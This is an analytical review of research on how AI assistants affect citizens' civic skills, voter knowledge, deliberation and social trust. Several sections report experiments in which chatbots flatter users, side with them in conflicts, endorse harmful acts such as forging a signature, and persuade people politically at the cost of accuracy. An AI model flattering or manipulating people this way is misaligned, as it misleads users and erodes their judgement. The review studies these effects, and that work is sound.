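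How people use AI when nobody supervises them may therefore matter more than how well it can teach. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a staff member whose team funds AI trials warns that the effects of unsupervised use could outweigh the gains from controlled programmes. Evidence of gains also calls for caution. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* reports that a journal has withdrawn a review that pooled earlier studies and found that ChatGPT helped students learn.

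### What voters learn from chatbots

Many voters who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have used a search engine or not looked at all, and most are not using it to avoid more demanding research. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares chatbots with search. Their survey of 2,499 people just after the 2024 UK general election suggests that up to 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote.

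The researchers then asked 1,147 people to research political topics such as immigration and climate change, some with a search engine and others with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, and the chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time. In another experiment with 1,711 people, the results hardly changed when the researchers told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed.

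For someone who would otherwise have searched the web, a chatbot is therefore about as good a source. The experiment could not show how years of chatbot use affect a person's ability to research a topic, because everyone took the final test right after a single research session that averaged less than 20 minutes.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher did test voters again without the AI tool. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, to build a chatbot that answered questions from California's 144-page official voter guide for 2024. That October, they gave 1,463 Californians either the chatbot or the guide and asked each person about one of three ballot measures, which covered the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties.

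The chatbot made people 18% more accurate and 10% faster on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, but it didn't help with basic questions. People who used it were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. When they could look into an aspect of the measure that mattered to them, they spent 80% longer on it than people with the guide, and they were 73% more likely to go on to other measures. Easier access led people to do more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry about delegation were right.

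A week later, Ash and colleagues gave both groups another quiz, this time without the chatbot or the guide, and found no difference in their scores, so the chatbot's earlier advantage had disappeared. They also asked people to explain how they meant to vote, had an AI grade the reasoning, and again found no difference. Within each group, those who had used the chatbot more during the week did better on the quiz, while those who had used the guide more gave better reasons for their vote. People chose how much to use either, so this may show only that different people like different tools. Still, it would be worth testing whether people learn to argue better by reading a long document than by asking questions.

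What people ask AI also matters. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 11.8% for help with a document, such as summarising or translating it. Another 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued. In the largest collection, elections made up 4.8% of political conversations, far less than legislation or government services. These users are not typical, because they agreed to release their conversations, used a site that compared models, or published the conversations themselves.

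The British experiment found no harm from requests for information, but Zu's categories don't show what people would have done without AI. A request to explain a planning notice could come from someone who would otherwise have worked through it alone, asked a neighbour or thrown it away. Only the first of these people loses practice in reading notices, and the last gains some.

### Better informed now, less able later

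The experiments on learning and those on voters can both be right, because they mostly measure different things. A driver who uses satellite navigation may reach every destination sooner and still be unable to find the way without it. Similarly, voters know more about a ballot measure while they have a chatbot to consult, but over the years they could still get worse at judging measures on their own.

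It is much less certain that people do get worse at civic tasks when they rely on AI. The clearest evidence of harm comes from students doing practice tasks for a skill they were still learning. The Italian children who grew up with entertainment television were also still learning. Most adults have never practised reading council budgets, with or without AI, so they have less to lose. The BallotBot result is mild evidence against the worry, since a week with a chatbot did no visible damage, but a week is very short and people in both groups could use their tool whenever they liked.

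All the models named in the experiments are now out of date. This matters less for the studies of learning than it might seem. Liu and colleagues supplied GPT-5 with the solution to every fraction problem, so a better model could not have given better answers. Newer assistants can finish more of a task by themselves, which leaves users less to practise. But the loss among Chinese students after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, while the tools were improving. The researchers suspect that students or teachers were adapting. The studies of voters probably understate the benefits of AI, since newer models can search for current information and should make fewer mistakes.

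No published study appears to have followed people's civic judgement over several years of AI use. Researchers could recruit a few thousand volunteers before a local election and give a randomly chosen half a free AI assistant for all their civic tasks. Every year, they would ask everyone to compare two unfamiliar candidates' records without help, and to spot a misleading claim in a council report. They would also need to record what people did with the time they saved. Most people can already get a chatbot, so AI use might not differ much between the two groups, and the study would need to be large enough to allow for that.

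There is good evidence that students learn less when AI does their practice for them, and some evidence that adults give up sooner after using it briefly. Nobody has yet shown that these effects carry over to citizenship. Civic judgement probably needs practice, as other skills do, but people may now delegate too little to AI for it to make much difference.

### A shared stock of knowledge

Ruth's effort may also help other people. If she works out for herself why a bus route disappeared, she may tell her neighbours which committee cut it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of what happens when AI removes the reason for such effort. Their examples come from medicine, investment and programming, but the reasoning extends fairly easily to politics.

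In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and knowledge of one's own situation, which is useless without the general kind. For Ruth, general knowledge would include how a council budget works, and specific knowledge would include which candidate fits her list. People who make an effort learn about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, though they get no reward for adding to it. AI gives people good advice about their situation but, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes.

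If *X* is how precise the shared knowledge is, *C* what everyone's effort adds to it and *D* how much the world changes in each period, then

*1/(next X) = 1/(X + C) + D*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 0.1 and both *X* and *C* are 5. The right-hand side is then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next *X* is 5 and the stock holds steady. If AI halves people's contributions to 2.5, the stock of knowledge falls to about 4.3 in the next period and settles at about 3.9, a loss of only about a fifth.

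The loss of general knowledge grows if people react to it. Knowing one's own situation is worth less when general knowledge is lower, so people make less effort and contributions fall again. The outcome then depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which economists call its elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about a third.

Above 4, a society with too little shared knowledge gradually loses what it has. More accurate AI raises the minimum the society needs to avoid this, and beyond a certain accuracy, shared knowledge falls towards zero however much there was at the start. Below 4, this collapse doesn't occur, but more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge. In either case, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently accurate AI eventually makes people worse off, even if it helped at first. Better ways to pool what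 people learn always help.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) complain mainly that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably varies a great deal. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning however good the AI gets. Politics is an odd case because people in the model learn in order to make better decisions for themselves, and a single voter gains almost nothing that way. Voters who study the candidates do so from duty or interest. With a better assistant, an interested voter might study as much as before, but a dutiful one might feel that the assistant had done the duty for her.

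Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures, and that people may spend the effort they save on something else that benefits everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated the first point in an extension of their model where AI produces general knowledge of its own. The stock of knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but their other conclusions still hold unless AI can fully replace what people contribute. In local politics, AI could replace much of that contribution, because budgets and minutes are public and an assistant can read them all. But some knowledge, such as which councillor never answers letters, is available to an assistant only if someone has written it down.

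The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. They caution that the same discussions may have moved to private chats and company websites. A move to private chats would still reduce what people add to shared knowledge, since others can't learn from those chats.

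One of their proposed tests seems to measure the wrong thing. They expect AI's advice to get worse in fields where people rely on it heavily, and would count steady quality as evidence against the model. But in the basic version of the model, AI's accuracy is fixed, so the advice stays just as good while people end up knowing too little to use it. A better test would be whether heavy users still understand enough to act on good advice, for example whether they know which official to take a well-drafted complaint to.

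In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations don't overlap and its people all want the same things. Real towns have older residents who learned how the council works before AI existed and can teach others. They also have a few enthusiasts who will read the committee papers no matter what an assistant can do. In the invented example, if such people keep up a tenth of the old contributions, the shared stock settles at 2, two-fifths of its former level, instead of vanishing. The town would then depend heavily on a handful of people.

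## Whether AI advice weakens deliberation

The few people who still read committee papers can help their town only if others talk, and sometimes argue, with them. An AI adviser could harm such arguments in two ways. The first is distortion, where the adviser sides with its user, so that people who disagree grow surer of themselves and less willing to give way. The second is substitution, where the adviser is so fair and well informed that people take their questions to it and stop arguing with one another. Making the adviser less flattering should reduce distortion but may increase substitution, because a fairer adviser is a better replacement for arguing with a neighbour.

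Suppose Ruth's council proposes to close the library on two weekdays and spend the savings on evening buses. Ruth opposes the plan, but her neighbour Tom, who works late shifts, supports it. If their AI assistants side with them, each arrives at the public hearing with good arguments for their own position and less patience for the other's. If the assistants explain both sides well, Ruth and Tom may both decide they don't need to attend. Ruth might then understand Tom's case perfectly, but Tom wouldn't know that, and neither would have had to find an arrangement the other could accept.

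### Chatbots that take their user's side

A chatbot will probably answer yes whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give this example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and partly blame training that uses people's feedback on a chatbot's answers.

Chatbots also take sides in quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The result held up when paid online workers judged the posts instead, so it does not depend on Reddit users'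 judgment alone. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

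Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission may explain part of the effect, and it would also do the most harm to deliberation. Warm and neutral replies influenced people's judgements equally. People trusted a reply less if they believed an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling AI advice is unlikely to offer much protection.

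### A flattering chatbot that brought people closer

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. In one, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount sent. The participant first said whether they were leaning towards sending a little or a lot. They then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes talking to a chatbot. Some chatbots behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while others had an extra instruction to make people feel confident about their leaning.

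Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised in all 30 tasks. But it still drew people together. Among participants who decided without AI, those leaning towards a high choice ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those leaning towards a low one. The chatbot moved the first group down by 0.113 and the second group up by 0.103, so the change in the gap was

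*−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216*

or about a fifth of the original distance. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task where it grew by an amount that was even marginally significant was deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee.

Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. In the analysis that best matches the question the researchers answered, the gap instead shrank, though by only 0.13 standard deviations.

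The likely explanation is that people who lean one way have usually thought of the reasons for it already. If Ruth's assistant gives her three reasons to keep the library open and two to pay for buses, she may already have known all three library reasons and neither bus reason. An answer that favors her side can then still teach her more about the other side. The ordinary chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that they were learning from it. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap didn't shrink more in tasks that people spent longer on.

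However, the chatbot with the extra instruction devoted 77% of its considerations to the participant's side, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people with no AI. It also raised their certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did, and apparently improved their accuracy less.

### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with AI that disapproved of what the user had done, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI at all. We therefore can't tell from Cheng and colleagues' results whether flattery made people less willing to make peace or criticism made them more willing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that willingness is 4.5 after talking to a flattering chatbot and 5 after talking to a critical one. Flattery accounts for the whole difference if people who talk to nobody would also score 5, and criticism accounts for it if they would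 score 4.5. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that received no advice would have avoided that problem.

It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts that the 800 participants described. Some may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case a chatbot that criticised them would have given bad advice. This is less of a problem in the experiments with imagined quarrels, where the forum had at least reached a verdict.

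The topics differ too. Admitting to having treated a sister badly hurts a person's pride more than changing their mind about a savings account. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's egos or identities are involved. Their tasks did include moral choices, such as how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser, and a question about a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The chatbot's effect on moral choices did not differ significantly from its effect on other choices. That is mildly reassuring about public questions, although few people would feel that their identity was at stake in a hypothetical inflation policy.

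A third difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann mostly observed real choices, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. Someone who says they won't apologise may later change their mind. But some of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 decisions were hypothetical, including the one about inflation, and the letters that Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote to the other person are close to actual behaviour.

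The choice of comparison probably matters most, because when Conlon and Schwardmann compared more sycophancy with less, they also found that more of it kept people further apart. The two teams disagree only about whether a typical chatbot does harm overall, which only Conlon and Schwardmann could measure. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is more useful to a company deciding how its model should respond to a user who has behaved badly.

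Neither comparison quite fits Ruth, who might have talked to Tom if she hadn't used AI. It also isn't always good for people's choices to converge. Koralus worried that a few AI systems might lead everyone to try the same things, which would also shrink the gap between people's choices. For tasks with correct answers, learning is the better explanation because accuracy rose too. For matters of taste or value, nobody can tell from the choices alone whether people considered more reasons or followed the same adviser.

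### Sycophancy about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that directly tested the political attitudes of 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, one told to question those views, or one given no special instructions. A fourth group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

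Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. This fits their own results fairly well, since ordinary chatbots did not polarize people in either study, while extra sycophancy pushed toward polarization.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the facts a chatbot gave from its praise. One-sided facts hardened attitudes the most, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of considerations predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A company could therefore keep the friendly manner that people like and still give them both sides. Checking that each statement is true would not be enough, because true statements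 can still add up to a one-sided account. A test of true and false statements can also miss a change in how strongly people hold their opinions, which may be why the British knowledge trial found so little effect from a chatbot that supported users' beliefs.

People are also bad at judging which chatbots are biased. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If Ruth's assistant mostly told her about the value of libraries, she might well call it fair and find Tom unreasonable for saying something different.

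### Whether users want more flattery

Cheng and colleagues expect market incentives to sustain sycophancy. Their participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Companies that train models to please people in the short run would therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to audit models for it before release.

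Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's side on average, but sycophancy had shown no clear upward trend since 2024.

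These findings are compatible if people prefer a moderate amount of sycophancy. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues ran, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and people preferred it to a critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred roughly the commercial level to something more sycophantic. Companies may therefore have little reason to add or remove sycophancy. To measure how strong this preference is, researchers would have to offer the same people chatbots ranging from harsh to fawning and let them choose over several months.

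### When a chatbot challenges expectations

Some chatbot conversations can make people less hostile to their political opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to explain their position on a political issue of their choice. Each then had a short conversation with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Party and opinion usually go together in real life, which makes it hard to tell which one people are reacting to, but a chatbot can present any combination of the two.

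The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards each party, from 0 to 100, and measured hostility as the rating for their own party minus the rating for the other. The gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The table compares each kind of chatbot with one from the participant's own party that agreed with them. The last two columns use five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to talk politics with that party again |
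|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

An opponent who agreed did the most to narrow the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, mainly by making them warmer towards the other side. An ally who disagreed also narrowed the gap, but mostly by making people cooler towards their own party, which is a less desirable way to reduce hostility. The effect of an opponent who disagreed disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. None of these effects depended on changing people's minds about the issue.

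Nearly all the effects had gone after at least a month. This is not surprising for one conversation of up to four exchanges, but deliberation between people may have longer-lasting effects. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, cites research in which such deliberation produced lasting reductions in partisan hostility. The experiment also had no group that skipped the political conversation. Its baseline was a chatbot that agreed with participants and shared their party, so part of the apparent improvement could reflect harm done by the agreeable chatbot.

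The quality of the discussions matters more for deliberation than the change in warmth. Kim and colleagues scored what participants wrote on measures such as how fully they explained themselves and how far they responded to the chatbot's points. Participants scored highest when they faced an opponent who disagreed, but that conversation also left them least willing to talk to that party again. If people argue best in conversations they would rather avoid, an assistant that gives them the conversations they want will give them less practice at arguing well.

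The researchers gave these chatbots a party and opinions, and an adviser stops respecting its user's autonomy when it pursues somebody else's aims instead of the user's. Persuasion experiments show how much influence such an adviser can have. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Methods that made models more persuasive, mostly by having them give more facts and evidence, also made them less accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), similar conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The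 approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. These experiments are strong evidence about what a campaign could do with a chatbot, but not about assistants that serve their users.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also serve a group instead of a single user. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who thought citizens create solidarity by arguing, to help people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

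1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and shows the group one or more of the winners.
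5. The members rank what they see and write criticisms of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election matters because the draft with the most first choices may not be the one that most people could live with. Suppose five residents are ranking three statements about the library. The first defends its present hours, the second proposes a six-month trial of shorter hours, and the third supports the cuts. Two residents rank them in that order, and two in the opposite order. Tom's friend Amina prefers the trial, then the present hours. Only she puts the trial first, so it would lose an ordinary vote. But in head-to-head votes, the trial beats the present hours by three to two with the support of Amina and the two who favor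 the cuts, and it beats the cuts by three to two with the support of Amina and the two who favor the present hours. The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, picks a statement that wins all its head-to-head votes whenever there is one.

In the main trials, published in 2024, groups of up to five British participants spent about 15 minutes on each question. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and liked the revised statements better than the first versions. Groups also ended less divided than they began. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group. In follow-up surveys, participants often said they had learned about other points of view, and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure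 to adopt one.

These are good results, but it is debatable how much deliberation took place. The participants wrote to the system and read what it produced, without dealing with each other directly. This protected them from embarrassment and let them speak freely, but it also meant that nobody had to answer an opponent or be seen to give way. Tessler and colleagues point out that trust, empathy and reciprocity, which often develop when people meet, are largely missing from such a process. They call it an open question whether people need these to reach a good proposal and to keep supporting it afterwards. The Habermas Machine also did the drafting, so Ruth and Tom missed the practice they would have had if they had spent an evening trying to word a compromise themselves.

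Tessler and colleagues, who include some of the system's designers, said in January 2026 that the system was also unproven for very large groups. Its statements might be bland, and a person could hardly check a summary of 1,000 opinions for invented ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that people can inspect the result at every stage. This method also needs testing. They add that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for some participants, such as those who don't write in standard English.

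Using the system for real decisions would create further problems. The system relies on people saying what they think, but Tom could pretend to want the library closed to pull the compromise towards shorter hours. Participants in an experiment have little reason to do this, but residents who could lose a bus do. Tessler and colleagues also ask whether people would still take part in good faith when the stakes were political, and whether enough of them would trust the system once a decision had gone against somebody.

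A fair comparison has to account for how rarely large groups deliberate. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation in the United States on who should receive donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, and that public hearings favour people with free time and confidence. Tom's late shifts would keep him from most hearings, so a system he could use at midnight might give him a say he doesn't have now. The system would complement Ruth's argument with him if it led them to meet, but it would replace that argument if the council decided a hearing was no longer needed.

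### When people stop arguing with each other

The best direct evidence on whether AI substitutes for other people comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their five experiments, with 3,075 participants, included a three-week study of a sample that matched the US population. By the end, people who talked to sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives outside the study. Given a choice of AI styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

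This shows that talking to AI can, within weeks, change how people feel about talking to each other. It doesn't establish that AI weakens deliberation, because the conversations were about personal matters and three weeks is too short to show whether people saw less of their friends. The AI was also sycophantic, so the study combined distortion with substitution and could not show whether people would drift away from each other if their adviser were fair and well informed but less flattering.

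AI already seems to be replacing some conversations in private life. In one survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. Myra Cheng, the lead researcher, told an interviewer that people should not use AI to replace conversations they would otherwise have with others, especially difficult ones (WYSU, 2026). This is sensible advice about personal life, but no one seems to have measured whether people who use AI for politics argue less with their neighbours, colleagues or relatives. Zu found that some users express political opinions to chatbots or argue with them, but this doesn't show that they talk less with people. They may do both, or may never have had anyone to talk to.

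AI might replace a lot of political talk without replacing much deliberation. Kim and colleagues point out that Americans mostly discuss politics with people who share both their party and their views. If AI replaces a conversation in which two friends agree that the council is useless, very little deliberation is lost. The conversations that matter most are between people who disagree and need a joint decision, such as parents on a school board. They can't get that decision from their separate assistants, so they may keep meeting however good the assistants become.

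But arguments need at least two people, so a few withdrawals could have a large effect. Imagine that a share *p* of the people in a town take their political questions only to AI and no longer start arguments with others. If they still join in when somebody else starts one, two people who meet will miss an argument only if both have withdrawn. The share of possible arguments that survives is then

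*1 − p²*

If they no longer join in either, an argument needs two people who have not withdrawn, and the share that survives is

*(1 − p)²*

The damage depends a good deal on whether people who have stopped looking for arguments will still have one when someone else starts it. When 30% of people have withdrawn, 91% of possible arguments survive if they will, and only 49% if they won't. A survey that only counted AI users would miss this difference, as well as the residents who don't use AI but have fewer people left to argue with.

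An experiment could measure both. Some months before a local vote, researchers could choose neighbourhoods at random, offer everyone in them a balanced AI adviser on the issue, and use other neighbourhoods as a comparison. They would ask residents, including those who never used the adviser, to keep a diary of whom they talked to about the vote and whether they disagreed. They could also count attendance at the hearing and record whether speakers answered each other or only read out prepared statements.

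## Whether AI use weakens trust and cooperation among citizens

Suppose the hearing takes place and the council votes to close the library on two weekdays, which Ruth opposed. She can accept the decision until the next election, or give up her Saturdays to campaign against it. Accepting it is easier if she believes Tom's side would have accepted defeat too, and campaigning is worth her time only if other people turn up. So her choice depends on what she expects of people she mostly doesn't know.

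Whether people obey unpopular rules depends on similar expectations. Suppose a town bans garden hoses during a drought. One resident in ten will obey whatever happens, one in ten never will, and the other eight in ten will obey if they expect at least half the town to do so. If they expect this, 90% of residents obey, but if they expect most people to cheat, only 10% do. Their expectation proves correct in both cases. The residents' values are also the same in both, but a few inspectors could enforce the ban only in the first.

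AI could therefore damage cooperation without making anyone less honest, either by leading people to think worse of each other or by giving them fewer chances to find out that others are reliable.

### Trust in strangers, in institutions and in AI

Ruth's expectations of other people with garden hoses are a matter of social trust. Her belief that the council will count the votes honestly is trust in an institution. That trust rests partly on rules, inspections and the power to sack people, so she can trust the council without thinking well of any particular official.

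Trust in AI also differs from trust in public officials and in other citizens. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* describes it as depending on how well a system does its tasks, the system's apparent aims, and people's sense of a relationship with it. Ruth might trust her assistant with a tax form, think the councillors are useless, and still lend a ladder to a neighbour she barely knows.

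Neighbours can build trust by exchanging favours. If Tom waters Ruth's plants and she takes in his parcels, each learns that the other is reliable. If AI assistants remind Ruth to water her plants and reroute Tom's parcels instead, both jobs get done, but neither neighbour learns anything about the other.

### Help that people used to get from each other

The best evidence that AI replaces such contact comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not mainly looking for company.

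Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw other people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. Their working hours did not change noticeably. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% described little or no change and about as many described an improvement. Roughly 8% said they had turned to people instead of AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

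The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported on their own social lives. The two-week group earned $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group earned $5.71. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people who depend on it most. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

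The follow-up is also hard to explain. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, even though people could use AI again. The two-week group said they were using it less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If AI use causes loneliness, going back to it should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had revived, or the follow-up survey missed some of the lonelier participants.

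### What companion chatbots do to people's social lives

Experiments that increased people's use of AI have found smaller effects on their dealings with others. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or a measure of social health that included feeling part of a community.

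Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the AI's inner workings so that it sought a relationship with some people and kept its distance from others. The relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health.

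In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their social lives, but they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more for a conflict. That is mildly reassuring, given that Cheng and colleagues found that flattering chatbots left people less willing to make amends.

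Adding ten minutes of chat to an ordinary day leaves most of the day unchanged, which may be why these trials found so little change in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues took away a tool that people already used routinely, and loneliness fell most among those who had had ChatGPT accounts the longest. The amount of time people spent on AI each day made no difference. For civic life, the help that assistants give may therefore matter more than the company they provide, because Ruth could stop asking Tom for advice without feeling any affection for her assistant.

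### Which way the cause runs

Surveys have found that people who use AI for company are lonelier, but have not established why. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers caution that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI may affect people's social lives, or that other circumstances may explain the link. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town might be lonely and also have time for a chatbot. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not left most of them without close friends.

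Following people over time does not by itself show that AI use makes them less sociable. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, while participants decided how much to use it. The study also had no group that went without AI.

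*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. People who used the chatbots more heavily for socializing tended to spend less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not tell which came first, and 63% of the original participants had dropped out by then.

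Chatbot use and loneliness may each cause the other. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. If so, a small initial change in either could grow, much as Ruth's fading skill could lead her to delegate more.

AI use doesn't always weaken relationships. In the interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said AI had helped them manage their relationships, while the others saw little or no effect. Some said it helped them understand the other person's view during a conflict. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time.

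### From company to trust in strangers

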